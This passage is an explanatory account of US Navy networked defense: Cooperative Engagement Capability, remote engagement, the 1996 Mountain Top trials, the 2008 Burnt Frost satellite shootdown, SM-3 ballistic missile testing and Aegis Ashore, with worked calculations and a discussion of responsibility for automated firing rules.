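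When a connection fails, the remaining units automatically recalculate the schedule in the same way and send data around the gap through other units. A track also continues if one radar loses the target, as long as another still detects it.

The network helps only while at least one sensor is tracking the missile, though. If the only aircraft tracking it stops supplying data while an interceptor is in flight, the ship has to guide the interceptor toward the missile's predicted position. After 4 seconds, a turning missile could again be 392 meters from that position.

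### The gain from putting the radar in the air

The horizon formula shows why the Navy wants an aircraft in the network. A ship's radar at 15 meters can detect a missile flying at 5 meters from about 25 kilometers away. For a radar on an aircraft at 7,500 meters, the distance is

4.12 × (√7,500 + √5) ≈ 366 kilometers

If the missile flies at 300 meters per second toward a ship directly below the aircraft, the warning time rises from 84 seconds to more than 20 minutes. The longer time is an upper limit, because the aircraft's radar may be too weak to detect a small missile so far away.

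Suppose instead that the ship fires when the missile is 150 kilometers away, using interceptors that average 800 meters per second and can reach that far. The first interceptor meets the missile 109 kilometers from the ship. If it misses, the crew can evaluate the result in 5 seconds and fire again. Repeating this gives the ship eight attempts before the missile gets within 8 kilometers, compared with two in the earlier example with only the ship's radar. If the crew takes a minute to decide on the first shot, the ship still has seven attempts.

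The ship can still send radio commands to an interceptor beyond its horizon if the interceptor flies high enough. At 109 kilometers, the interceptor has to stay above about 510 meters for the ship's radar to reach it. The ship's illuminator cannot reach a target missile flying 5 meters above the sea at that distance, so either another unit has to illuminate the target or the interceptor needs its own radar.

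### Cues, launch on remote and engage on remote

A ship can use another unit's radar data to varying degrees. It can use the data only as a cue for where its own radar should search. In launch on remote, the ship fires before its own radar has the target, but that radar takes over before the intercept. In engage on remote, the ship relies on the other unit's radar through the intercept.

| Method | Data for aiming at launch | Target data in flight | Final homing |
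|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Firing ship's radar | Firing ship's radar | Ship's illuminator or interceptor's own radar |
| Launch on remote | Another unit's radar | The other unit's radar, then the firing ship's | Ship's illuminator or interceptor's own radar |
| Engage on remote | Another unit's radar | Another unit's radar | An illuminator aimed with the other unit's data, or interceptor's own radar |

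The firing ship still sends the interceptor its commands in all three cases.

With a cue from the network, the ship's radar needs fewer of the repeated looks it normally takes to form a track. If the network has already located the target precisely, a phased-array radar can pick it up with a single high-power beam. A ship's combat system can start this search automatically for any track that meets the ship's own threat criteria.

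Launch on remote gains a little more against a sea-skimming missile. If the ship fires when the missile is 27.5 kilometers away, just beyond the horizon, the interceptor meets it at 20 kilometers, compared with 14 kilometers in the earlier example without the network. The ship's own radar has about 17 seconds to take over.

A ship that engages on remote with an SM-2 and its own illuminator still can't hit targets past the horizon. This kind of engagement is most useful when jamming, rain or echoes from land keep the ship's radar from tracking a target that its illuminator can still reach. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a paper by APL staff, describes remote engagement as "essentially transparent" to the operators. This makes it easier to use, but the crew may also pay less attention to whose radar they are relying on.

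### The Mountain Top trials of 1996

The Navy had been considering ways to hit low targets beyond a ship's horizon since the mid-1970s. In one early idea, which engineers called a "forward pass," a ship would send a Standard Missile toward an F-14, whose radar would then illuminate the target. By the 1990s CEC could supply the precise data this required, but the available fire control radars and illuminators were too heavy for an aircraft, so the engineers put them on a mountain.

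The site was on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, 3,800 feet (1,158 meters) above the sea, so a missile flying at 5 meters would come over the horizon about 149 kilometers away. The site had an experimental search radar with a prototype antenna for the Navy's E-2C radar aircraft, along with a tracking radar and illuminator from the older Tartar missile system. The Aegis cruiser Lake Erie was offshore with SM-2s. An illuminator high above the target produces stronger reflections from the sea, so engineers had given these missiles a receiver that could filter out those reflections.

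In each of the three firings, in January and February 1996, a BQM-74 drone flew out 80 nautical miles, turned back and descended to imitate a subsonic cruise missile. The search radar detected it, and CEC sent the measurements to the ship. When Lake Erie ordered the engagement, CEC directed the Tartar radar to the drone. The ship launched an SM-2 and guided it with data from the mountain. The mountain's illuminator lit up the drone for the last part of the missile's flight.

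The first interceptor hit its drone directly, well beyond the ship's horizon. Zinger and Krill call this the first engagement of a low-flying target past the firing ship's horizon. The second interceptor damaged its drone, which flew toward the ship and crossed in front of the mountain's radars.

The third drone flew along a line that passed through both the ship and the mountain. When Lake Erie first ordered the engagement, the Tartar radar could not pick up the drone, because the direct echo and its reflection from the sea were canceling each other out. CEC reported that it could not provide the data. The operator ordered the engagement again after the drone had flown out of the area where the echoes canceled, and the interceptor hit the drone.

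These results were impressive, but they came under very favorable conditions. The engineers had spent 30 months preparing, they had predicted the fade, and the drones attacked one at a time. The radar was also on a mountain, which, unlike an aircraft, doesn't move or run out of fuel. Three hits in three attempts is a small sample even for measuring success under those conditions. A system with a true success rate of only 37 percent would hit all three targets about 5 percent of the time.

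### The software conflicts of the late 1990s

The Navy had already sent CEC on a trial deployment to the Mediterranean in 1994 and 1995, and Congress was pressing for faster progress. Getting the network to work with the other computers on an ordinary ship proved harder than hitting the drones.

In 1998, new software on the cruisers Vicksburg and Hue City did not work properly with CEC. The Navy had spent $10 million upgrading the ships' computers, but the cruisers had "limited ability to launch weapons," according to Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998). Richard Price, a naval analyst at GAO, blamed the attempt to combine old and new systems from different suppliers, each with its own programs and databases. The Navy kept both cruisers from deploying with their battle group and postponed CEC's operational evaluation from fiscal 1998 to fiscal 2000.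 GAO recommended that Congress cut $47.3 million from the program.

The evaluation finally took place in spring 2001. The Pentagon approved full production for ships in April 2002, and the program reached full operational capability in May 2005, according to the Department of Defense's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR)* (2023).

Some problems remained after these approvals. In *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, covering fiscal 2003, DOT&E accepted the ship version as effective but explained that some fixes required changes to connected combat systems. It found no evidence that the Navy would soon demonstrate most of the corrections. A year later, DOT&E reported that conflicts with ships' combat systems and data links still kept operators from getting the full benefit of CEC. In fiscal 2006, according to DOT&E, operators lacked the skill in multi-ship CEC operations needed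 to complete an evaluation with a carrier and Aegis destroyers. Because the network normally runs itself, its operators get little practice at managing it when something goes wrong.

### Tests with the SM-6, the E-2D and the F-35

Naval Integrated Fire Control–Counter Air (NIFC-CA) is the Navy's way of doing what Mountain Top did without equipment on a mountain. The E-2D, a carrier-based radar aircraft, detects the target and sends measurements through CEC to a ship with Aegis Baseline 9. The ship fires an SM-6, which has its own radar, so the aircraft does not need an illuminator.

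In June 2014, the destroyer John Paul Jones tested NIFC-CA in three live firings at sea. DOT&E counted all three as successful and agreed they showed a basic capability. But the targets did not represent modern threats, the conditions were not realistic, and the scenarios were too easy to show that it met the Navy's own requirements. The Navy nonetheless deployed NIFC-CA in fiscal 2015 with the first carrier group to have both the E-2D and Baseline 9. DOT&E still considered its effectiveness in realistic conditions "undetermined."

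In September 2016, a Marine Corps F-35B took the place of the radar aircraft in a test at White Sands, New Mexico. The fighter detected a target beyond the horizon of Desert Ship, a land installation that imitates an Aegis ship, and sent the data to a ground station over its own data link. Aegis then intercepted the target with an SM-6. The test showed that Aegis could use an F-35's measurements, but it relied on a ground station to receive them, which a destroyer at sea would not have nearby.

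The whole chain has remained difficult to test. DOT&E judged a fiscal 2023 test of CEC on Aegis ships inadequate because of problems with SM-6 availability and E-2D reliability. DOT&E also reported that the Navy took no action in fiscal 2024 on a 2020 recommendation to test the E-2D's version of CEC.

### The network today

CEC was on more than 140 ships, aircraft and land units by 2018, according to a note added that year to Bath's article. The Department of Defense planned for 380 sets at the end of 2023, including 30 for development. Cruisers, destroyers, carriers and some amphibious ships use it, as do radar aircraft and Marine Corps units on land. Australia, Canada and Japan are partners in the program. Getting CEC to work with so many different systems was still listed as a technical risk, as it had been in 1995.

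Test data on the current versions of CEC is limited. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) finds too little data to judge the effectiveness of the version on the newest Aegis Baseline 9 ships, even after the cruiser Chosin's exercises with the destroyer Mustin in March 2025. DOT&E now expects to report on that version after testing ends in fiscal 2028, 23 years after the program reached full operational capability. In December 2023, a supporting unit's equipment failed during a test with a Zumwalt destroyer, so testers could not evaluate how well CEC distributed data.

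The Navy is also developing a successor, CEC Increment II, which should connect more units and support electronic warfare and combat against surface ships. Its first version has been to sea on the amphibious ship Richard M. McCool Jr., and the Navy plans to begin operational testing of it in fiscal 2027.

### Who decides when ships share an identification

CEC can share rules as well as measurements. In the design that APL's staff described in 1995, an operator on one ship, the net control unit, could enter an identification rule that every unit in the network would then apply. The rule could use a track's speed, its IFF replies and its position relative to borders and airways. The net control unit could also activate a rule for recommending which ship should engage which target.

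Suppose this shared rule labels a track hostile if it is outside the airways, flying faster than 150 meters per second and not giving the encrypted IFF reply. A destroyer has its own Auto-Special rule to fire at hostile tracks that approach within 60 kilometers. An airliner leaves its airway to avoid a storm and heads toward the destroyer. The shared rule labels it hostile, and the destroyer fires when it comes within 60 kilometers, even though nobody on the destroyer identified it as hostile and nobody on the net control unit ordered a shot.

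The destroyer's captain is still responsible, having chosen to let the computer fire at anything with that label. This answer is clear and gives captains a good reason to be careful with shared labels, but it explains less well who made the mistake. The officer who wrote the shared rule may not have known that another ship would automatically fire at targets it labeled "hostile," and the captain may not have known how loosely the rule defined that word. Both need to examine the two rules together, as a ship's doctrine review board does with that ship's own rules.

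Sharing data can make identification more accurate. If each of three ships has an independent 10 percent chance of missing a friendly aircraft's IFF reply, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 percent. CEC also attaches IFF replies to tracks along with the radar measurements, which makes a misattributed reply like the one on Vincennes less likely. Sharing does not help if the aircraft's transponder is broken, because it will not reply to any of the ships.

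The greater danger is that crews may mistake agreement between ships for independent confirmation. If three crews each have a 1 percent chance of misidentifying an aircraft and judge it independently, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. If they all rely on the same label, and it has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance is 1 percent. In 1988, some sailors on Sides recognized the airliner. A shared picture could have helped them correct the crew of Vincennes, or it could have persuaded them that the Vincennes crew was right.

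Operators can check a track on the CEC display, which can show the sensors contributing to it, its history and the rules that apply to it. They may not have time to do this in a saturation raid. Network and identification faults also contributed to the Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy fighter in December 2024.

A sensible precaution would be to require a human order before the ship fires at a target that its own radar is not tracking. In the example of the missile 150 kilometers away, the ship loses one of its eight attempts if the crew spends a minute checking with the unit that detected the missile. The case for Auto-Special is much stronger when a missile has just come over the horizon, and by then the ship's own radar can usually detect it.

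## Shooting down a satellite: Operation Burnt Frost, 2008

On February 20, 2008, the cruiser Lake Erie, which had hit drones beyond its horizon in the Mountain Top trials, destroyed an American spy satellite 247 kilometers above the Pacific. The ship launched on remote, firing a modified SM-3, an interceptor built to hit ballistic missiles in space. The crew had about six weeks to prepare and knew exactly what they were shooting at. People still dispute whether the shootdown was necessary.

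### From a dead satellite to a presidential order

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, launched USA-193 in December 2006 and soon lost contact with it. The satellite weighed about 5,000 pounds, including 1,000 pounds of unused hydrazine, a toxic fuel. About a month after the launch, the NRO asked Nicholas Johnson, NASA's chief scientist for orbital debris, whether something might have hit it. Johnson asked what would happen when the satellite fell to Earth. He later told the story in *Operation Burnt Frost* (Johnson, 2021). Day's *Burning Frost, the view from the ground* summarizes and questions his account.

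In early December 2007, about three months before the satellite was due to fall, the head of the NRO took the problem to General Kevin Chilton of US Strategic Command. Officials briefed President George W. Bush on January 8. The Space Review's *Assessing the hazards of space hydrazine, and the media reportage of it*, by space writer James Oberg, reports that missile defense officials opposed shooting down the satellite because it would take time and money from their own work. Chilton warned Bush that people would call it a test of an anti-satellite weapon. Chilton recalled that Bush answered, "I don't care what people will say."

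The planners chose a ship partly because they could move it to follow the satellite's path over the ground, which shifted every day, and to choose where the debris would fall. The government announced the plan on February 14, and Lake Erie sailed the same day.

### Changing the radar, the fire control and the seeker

The satellite was higher and faster than any target Aegis had intercepted. It flew at about 7.6 kilometers per second, and General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the combined speed of satellite and interceptor at roughly 22,000 miles per hour, or 9.8 kilometers per second. If the SM-3's seeker detects a target 200 kilometers away at that closing speed, the missile has about 20 seconds to steer into it, compared with 40 at half the speed. According to Antonelli in *Satellite Shootdown*, an account from the Aegis missile defense program, the engineers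 therefore needed more accurate guidance and a radar and seeker that could detect the satellite from farther away.

The radar software limited how fast a target could be. Captain Randall Hendrickson, who commanded Lake Erie, said in *Navy crew feels proud after blasting satellite* (Park, 2008) that programmers had to "take the caps off of the programs." Antonelli also mentions defaults that keep Aegis from engaging friendly tracks, which were presumably a problem because the satellite was American. Lockheed Martin's engineers rewrote hundreds of lines of code and tested them with sailors at the Aegis test site in New Jersey. Garamone reports in *Lake Erie Crew Describes Satellite Shot* that the crew tracked the satellite on earlier passes to measure how strongly it reflected radar. The programmers used those measurements too.

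The seeker homes in on heat, which was a separate problem because the satellite had been dead for over a year. The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so an object at −20°C radiates only about half as much as one at 30°C. Oberg writes that the planners chose a trajectory that made the satellite as bright as possible in infrared.

It is less clear how precisely the missile could aim at the fuel tank, which was about a meter across. In *Five Myths About the Satellite Smash-Up* (Lakdawalla, 2008), published a week after the shot, Oberg calls a precision strike on the tank a misconception. In his later article, he says the engineers programmed the missile to shift its aim toward the tank at the last moment. The later article may be better informed, since he interviewed senior officials for it, but none of the people he names in it describes the shift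 in aim.

The SM-3 destroys its target by collision, without an explosive. Its warhead weighed 55 pounds, or 25 kilograms, so the energy of the impact was about

½ × 25 × 9,800² ≈ 1.2 billion joules

which is as much as nearly 290 kilograms of TNT releases.

### One chance a day

The satellite circled the Earth about every 90 minutes, but the Navy had only one chance a day to hit it, lasting tens of seconds. A senior military official explained why in a briefing that SpaceNews published. The planners wanted the three orbits after the hit to pass over as much water as possible, because they expected more than half of the debris to come down during those orbits. They also wanted daylight, so that cameras could help show whether the missile had hit the tank.

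APL worked out where the ship should be and when it should fire. Its analysts built a computer model of the satellite and corrected it with tracking data. Each day they received new coordinates from the military's space operations center in California and converted them into a form the ship could use. Old coordinates soon became useless because air resistance was changing the orbit, and a satellite that arrives 5 seconds early is 38 kilometers ahead of its predicted position.

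The operation also had to fit between two dates. Chilton, a former astronaut, would not allow a shot until the space shuttle Atlantis had landed, which it did on February 20. After about February 29, the satellite might start to tumble in the upper atmosphere and become nearly impossible to track.

The ship had little time, because a satellite orbiting at 247 kilometers comes over the horizon about 1,800 kilometers away and can be directly overhead in just under four minutes. CelesTrak's *USA 193 Post-Shootdown Analysis* (2008) calculates from the Pentagon's video that Lake Erie fired 38.5 seconds after the satellite rose above its horizon. Thanks to the remote data, the crew did not have to wait for SPY-1 to find the satellite. The missile hit the satellite about 170 seconds after launch, according to a newspaper report that CelesTrak cites.

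### Who decided, and what the computers did

The captain normally has the authority to fire an SM-3. For this shot, Bush gave that authority to Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who was to act on Chilton's recommendation. The official in the SpaceNews briefing said Bush did so because the situation was unique, the system had been modified and there was time for a decision at that level. The official said the chain of command had "a series of no votes," held by people who could stop the shot if conditions were wrong, and "very few yes votes." Most of the checklist was automated, so officials would hear at once if, for instance, the ship lost communications.

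On February 20 the forecast was for high seas, but Lake Erie reported waves of only two to three feet, and worse weather was on the way. Gates approved the shot while flying to Hawaii, at about 1:40 p.m. Washington time according to *Gates Pleased by Mission's Success* (Baker, 2008), or about 1:00 according to the Missile Defense Agency's *One-Time Mission*. The ship fired at 10:26 p.m.

| Step | Who or what did it |
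|---|---|
| Order the operation | President Bush |
| Approve the shot that day | Gates, on Chilton's recommendation |
| Check the conditions | A mostly automated checklist, with people able to stop the shot |
| Keep the firing solution up to date | Aegis, using remote tracking data |
| Launch the missile | The crew of Lake Erie |
| Find the satellite and send the missile commands | SPY-1 and the Aegis computers |
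| Steer into the satellite | The SM-3 |
| Make the weapons safe afterward | The crew |

Accounts differ on who launched the missile. Park names Lieutenant Commander Andrew Bates, the combat systems officer, while a Navy photo caption in *Navy Missile Likely Hit Fuel Tank on Disabled Satellite* (Gilmore, 2008) names Fire Controlman Andrew Jackson. *Satellite smasher back at Pearl* (Nakaso, 2008) says only that Bates led the team. Perhaps Bates gave the order and Jackson pressed the button. Either way, a person launched the missile, so the ship was not using Auto-Special.

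People had weeks to decide whether to destroy the satellite, so they had no reason to leave that decision to a computer. After launch, the missile and satellite approached each other at nearly 10 kilometers per second, too fast for people to have done the computers' work.

### The debris

The next day, Cartwright was 80 to 90 percent sure that the missile had broken open the tank. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Gen. Cartwright from the Pentagon* (2008), he cited a fireball, a cloud of vapor and traces of hydrazine detected from aircraft. He had seen no debris larger than a football. On February 25 the department announced that it was confident the tank was gone.

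CelesTrak counted 174 pieces of debris in the official catalog. The highest reached 2,689 kilometers, and some passed within 5 kilometers of other spacecraft, including the International Space Station. Debris from a collision at 247 kilometers can climb that high because the impact speeds some pieces up. But their orbits still bring them back to about the collision height or lower, where the thin air gradually slows them until they fall.

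The Pentagon first estimated that the debris would take 40 days to fall from orbit. The last pieces stayed up until October 2009, about 20 months after the shot, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Soviet Space, Orbital Debris Expert Nick Johnson Passes Away*. By comparison, Cartwright predicted in Air & Space's *Satellite Shoot-Down* that debris from China's anti-satellite test of January 2007 would stay up for 20 to 40 years.

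### How dangerous was the hydrazine?

American safety guidelines call for action if a falling satellite has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. Oberg reports that the government's estimates of the chance of a casualty from USA-193 ranged from 1 in 45 to 1 in 25. Geoffrey Forden of MIT, a critic of the operation, gave a similar estimate in *4 Questions from Geoff Forden* (2008) of at most a 3.5 percent chance that the hydrazine would affect anyone if the tank reached the ground intact. The main disagreement was over whether the tank would reach the ground intact.

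NASA's case depended on the fuel being frozen. In a study by two NASA contractors, Robert Kelley and William Rochelle, the hydrazine started at 214 kelvin (−59°C) and would begin to melt at 275. Warming 453.6 kilograms of it that much takes

453.6 × 1,559 × (275 − 214) ≈ 43 million joules

where 1,559 is the energy in joules needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. In their simulation the hydrazine absorbed only 29 million, so it stayed solid.

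The scientist Yousaf Butt obtained the study through a freedom of information request and criticized it in *On the technical study of USA 193's fuel tank reentry*, published in The Space Review. Kelley and Rochelle had written that the real starting temperature was probably higher, and Butt suggested about 260 kelvin. The fuel would then need only about 11 million joules to reach its melting point. Melting hydrazine takes about 395,000 joules per kilogram, so the remaining 18 million joules or so would melt only about a tenth of it. This correction alone does not remove the danger, and it fits the prediction by NASA's head, Michael Griffin, that the tank would land full of "slush hydrazine."

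Butt's other objection is more serious. The tank was only 76 percent full, so part of its wall would have had no frozen fuel behind it to absorb heat. NASA's model instead spread the fuel evenly around the inside of the tank. Butt calculated that the bare part of the wall would burn through at an altitude of about 48 kilometers, and that air pressure would then break the tank apart at about 33 kilometers, scattering the fuel harmlessly.

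Andrew Higgins, a mechanical engineer at McGill University, disagreed, arguing in The Space Review's *The physics of reentering fuel tanks* that the tank would probably have survived. Officials also pointed to a similar tank that reached the ground after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. NASASpaceflight's *Lindsey briefs astronaut corp on USA 193 risks* (2008) points out that Columbia's heat shield had protected its tanks, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

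Butt's argument makes it doubtful that the tank would have survived, but the critics need to be almost certain that it would not. On Forden's figure, an intact tank would have a 3.5 percent chance of harming someone, so the overall risk is more than 1 in 10,000 if the tank has more than about a 0.3 percent chance of reaching the ground intact. The comparison is rough, because the guideline is for deaths and Forden counted any harm, but even a 5 percent chance of survival would put the risk well over the limit.

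The cost is harder to defend. Rear Admiral Brad Hicks, who ran the Aegis missile defense program, told Nakaso that the operation cost about $100 million. Even if the tank had been certain to survive reentry, that would be nearly $3 billion for each harmful landing prevented. Forden thought the NRO should have fitted a valve to release the fuel automatically if the satellite lost contact with the ground.

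### A safety measure or a weapons test

*The U.S. satellite shootdown* (Podvig, 2008) calls the operation an anti-satellite weapon test that had no benefits and fostered distrust of the United States. The Pentagon's press secretary, Geoff Morrell, had responded to such suspicions before the shot by noting that the country had already tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985: "Been there, done that." Day finds this unconvincing because the 1985 weapon had long been retired and the United States had no publicly known replacement.

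Johnson wrote that in the secret meetings he attended, he never heard any reason for the operation except protecting people. He also pointed out that concern about the tank went back to the summer of 2007. This is good evidence against a cover story invented at the last minute. But China's test was in January 2007, so some officials could still have welcomed a chance to respond to it. As Day notes, Johnson did not take part in the foreign policy discussions, and the records of those discussions are still secret.

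Whatever the motive, the shot showed that Aegis could destroy a satellite. UN Geneva's *United States Informs Conference on Disarmament of Decision to Disable Failing Satellite* (2008) reports that the United States promised the conference it would not keep this ability. The Navy removed the changes from its ships and missiles, but engineers who had made them in weeks could presumably make them again. Day adds, however, that the SM-3 of the time could not reach much higher than it did in this shot, which left most satellites out of range.

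China and Russia both criticized the operation, but Anatoly Perminov, the head of Russia's civilian space agency, had said four days before the shot that destroying the satellite was "the inevitable and right thing to do" if it really was out of control. A former chief of the Czech general staff and an editorial in the Times of India also supported the decision, according to The Space Review. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation worried that other countries would use the American shot as a standard for their own anti-satellite tests. A country that copied it closely would at least announce the shot in advance and hit a satellite low enough for the debris to come down within two years.

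## Ballistic missile defense from ships and from Aegis Ashore

A crew defending a city against a ballistic missile has a few minutes, whereas Lake Erie's crew had about six weeks to prepare for the 2008 satellite shot. The missile burns its fuel soon after launch, coasts through space on an arc and then falls on its target. The SM-3 interceptor hits it during the coast, above the atmosphere. In December 2023 the Navy had 49 ships that could fire SM-3s, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops these defenses for the Pentagon, planned for 69 by 2030. Japan has eight such ships.

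### Minutes instead of seconds

Suppose that Iran fires a missile at a city 1,500 kilometers away. On a flat Earth without air, a missile launched at 45 degrees to cover a distance R stays in flight for

T = √(2R/g) = √(2 × 1,500,000 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 553 seconds

or a little over nine minutes, where g is the acceleration of gravity. It climbs to 375 kilometers, a quarter of its range, and spends nearly eight minutes above 100 kilometers, where the air is thin enough for an SM-3 to work.

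The sea-skimming missile in the earlier examples stayed below the horizon until it was 84 seconds from the ship, but the ballistic missile climbs so high that it rises above the horizon of a ship near the city within a minute of launch. The sensitivity of the ship's radar then limits detection, because the warhead is small and far away.

If the ship's SPY-1 radar can track the warhead from 700 kilometers away, it finds the warhead 221 seconds before impact. The warhead falls below 100 kilometers with 40 seconds left, so the interceptor has to reach it by then. An interceptor that averages 2.5 kilometers per second needs about 60 seconds to get there. The crew has to fire at least 100 seconds before impact, which leaves them about two minutes to decide, compared with 47 seconds against the slower sea-skimming missile.

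A radar closer to Iran could help a great deal. If it tracks the missile from one minute after launch and sends the data to the ship, the crew has about six and a half minutes. They may also be able to fire early, see whether the first interceptor hits and fire again.

### From the satellite's warning to the collision

Satellites give the first warning by detecting the heat of the missile's exhaust. Computers combine the satellites' observations and pass them to Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications (C2BMC), a network that connects American missile defenses around the world. C2BMC can direct a forward radar, the transportable AN/TPY-2, toward the missile. It then relays the radar's track to ships, which can use it to aim their own radars or to launch interceptors.

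Once the missile's engine stops, almost nothing but gravity affects its path, so computers can predict where it will land. But the range increases with the square of the speed, so measuring the speed 1 percent too high puts the predicted landing point 2 percent too far away, which is 30 kilometers in this example. The crew may need to track the missile longer to tell whether it will hit the city or empty desert.

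Aegis uses the target's predicted path to calculate the firing solution. Three rocket stages carry the SM-3 out of the atmosphere while the ship sends it updates by radio. The interceptor then releases its kinetic warhead. The warhead's heat-sensing seeker finds the target, and small thrusters push the warhead sideways into the target's path.

If the seeker finds the target 200 kilometers away and they approach each other at 6 kilometers per second, the warhead has 33 seconds to steer. To correct an aiming error d in t seconds, it needs a sideways acceleration of

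a = 2d/t²

Correcting a 1-kilometer error over 33 seconds requires an acceleration of 1.8 meters per second squared. If the seeker finds the target with only 10 seconds left, the same correction requires 20 meters per second squared, about eleven times as much. The warhead carries little fuel, so it depends on the radars to guide it to nearly the right place.

Ships carry several versions of the SM-3. The Block IB has a better seeker and thrusters than the Block IA. The Block IIA, which Japan helped develop and pay for, is wider along most of its length, so it holds more fuel and flies faster. If an SM-3 misses, an SM-6, which carries an explosive warhead, may be able to hit the incoming missile after it falls back into the atmosphere.

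### The test record from 2002 to 2025

Aegis interceptors had hit 44 targets in 55 attempts by August 2021, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021). Ten of those attempts used the SM-2 or SM-6. The SM-3 hit its target in 36 of the other 45, or 80 percent.

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2002 | First SM-3 intercept on the agency's list | Hit |
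| November 6, 2007 | Two targets at once | Both hit |
| April 14, 2011 | First ballistic missile intercept by launch on remote | Hit |
| June 21, 2017 | Second intercept test of the Block IIA | Miss |
| December 10, 2018 | First intercept by engage on remote | Hit |
| November 16, 2020 | First target of intercontinental range | Hit |
| December 10, 2024 | First intercept from Guam | Hit |

In the 2011 test, the destroyer O'Kane fired using data from an AN/TPY-2 radar on Wake Island. In 2018, a land-based Aegis installation in Hawaii fired the interceptor. According to Naval Technology, the target was an intermediate-range missile released from a C-17 transport aircraft. The head of the Missile Defense Agency told Congress in 2020 that engage on remote increased the area one Aegis unit could defend sevenfold. If the area is roughly circular, its radius grows by a factor of about 2.6.

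Equipment faults caused seven of the nine SM-3 failures. These included two thruster malfunctions and faults in a seeker and a rocket motor. The Block IIA failed two tests in a row, in June 2017 and January 2018, before it hit its targets in October and December 2018.

The agency blames operator error for the other two failures. In December 2006 the error kept the ship from launching its SM-3. In June 2017 the interceptor turned away from its target. Press reports at the time said that a sailor on the destroyer John Paul Jones had mistakenly labeled the target as friendly. A wrong identification also contributed to the opposite error in 1988, when Vincennes fired at an airliner.

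With 36 hits in 45 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent. If the rate is 80 percent, two independent shots at a missile have a 96 percent chance of at least one hit.

### The intercontinental target of 2020

Congress had ordered the agency to find out whether a Block IIA could stop a simple intercontinental ballistic missile. For the test, the Army launched a target from Kwajalein in the Marshall Islands, and the destroyer John Finn waited hundreds of miles east of Hawaii. Satellites detected the launch, but the crew had limited data because few sensors cover that part of the Pacific. They moved the ship to improve their chances and fired using the best firing solution they had.

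Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then the agency's director, said that the target's position was more uncertain than in any earlier test, and that the kinetic warhead had maneuvered more than ever before to hit it. The hit is impressive because an intercontinental missile flies roughly twice as fast as the missile in the 1,500-kilometer example.

GAO objected that the test took place under "highly favorable conditions" and was not an operational test, and warned that defending the United States this way would take considerable money and time. Hill answered that the test was meant only to show whether such an intercept was feasible, and that the agency would try a more complex target within a couple of years. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers fiscal 2025, lists no Aegis intercept of an intercontinental target that year.

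### Decoys and scripted tests

Critics of missile defense have argued for decades that decoys can defeat any interceptor that works in space. Air slows a light balloon much more than a heavy warhead, but in space the two travel side by side, so the interceptor's seeker has to tell them apart by their heat.

The Block IB's seeker measures two bands of infrared instead of one. In a single band, a large, cool balloon can look as bright as a small, warm warhead. Comparing the two bands gives a better estimate of an object's temperature. But an enemy can heat the balloon or put the warhead inside one. Whether the seeker would still pick out the warhead depends on secret details of the seeker and the enemy's countermeasures.

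DOT&E credits Aegis with intercepting missiles whose warheads separate in flight, including in complicated cases. But it says neither flight tests nor simulations have covered all the expected threats, their features and raid sizes. Tests across American missile defense have included only a limited variety of realistic countermeasures, jamming and debris. The Missile Defense Agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate a new ability, which makes the test less like combat. In December 2024, DOT&E rejected a version of the agency's test plan because the plan lacked resources for future flight tests.

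In its 2021 record, the agency responded that testing had given it confidence in the basic design and effectiveness of its defenses, and that flight tests provide data to check its simulations. This is a reasonable use of a small number of expensive tests only if the simulations are good enough. DOT&E found significant gaps in the simulations' accreditation. The agency also stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole defense in fiscal 2024, and DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the defense without one.

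### Aegis Ashore in Romania and Poland

A ship has to leave its station for fuel, repairs and crew rest, while a site on land can stay in place all year. The Navy estimates that four destroyers based at Rota, Spain, can patrol the Mediterranean as much as ten based on the American east coast.

Aegis Ashore puts the radar and computers of an Aegis ship in a building that resembles the ship's superstructure, next to a launcher with 24 SM-3s. That is enough to engage twelve incoming missiles if the crew fires two SM-3s at each. The United States announced sites in Romania and Poland in 2009 to protect Europe from countries such as Iran. The Romanian site was certified for operations in May 2016. Construction in Poland began that month and was due to end in 2018, but problems with the contractor delayed it for years. NATO declared the site ready in July 2024.

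American sailors run both sites, but the Navy has wanted to give up the job. In 2021 its chief listed Aegis Ashore among the missions he hoped to shed, and Rear Admiral Paul Schlise said "Sailors really belong at sea". The Army was the obvious alternative, but its soldiers had no experience with Aegis.

One of Russia's main objections to the sites is that they could weaken its nuclear deterrent by shooting down its missiles. The United States has replied that the sites are in the wrong place to intercept Russian missiles flying over the Arctic toward America, and that a few dozen interceptors could not stop Russia's arsenal. The argument about numbers is the stronger one, especially since the 2020 test showed that a Block IIA can hit an intercontinental target.

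Russia's other objection is that the Mark 41 launcher, which also holds Tomahawk cruise missiles on ships, could let the sites attack Russia. Until 2019 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned land-based launchers for such missiles. American officials said that the sites lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. The United States then left the treaty and, within weeks, launched a Tomahawk from a Mark 41 on land. The test showed that a land-based Mark 41 could be adapted to fire Tomahawks, but not that the Romanian launchers could already do so. Inspectors could check what a launcher contains, but the United States might still install Tomahawks later.

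The United States is also building an Aegis system on Guam. Hills would block the view from a single site, so the designers are spreading the radars and launchers around the island. In the December 2024 test there, an SM-3 hit a medium-range missile that a new radar, the TPY-6, had tracked from shortly after launch. Collins (2026), the Missile Defense Agency's director, told Congress to expect an interim defense of the island by 2027 and the first full version by 2029.

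### Japan's canceled sites and new ships

Japan also planned two Aegis Ashore sites but suspended and then canceled them in June 2020 because of rising costs and technical problems. The best-known problem was that the interceptors' boosters might fall on people living nearby.

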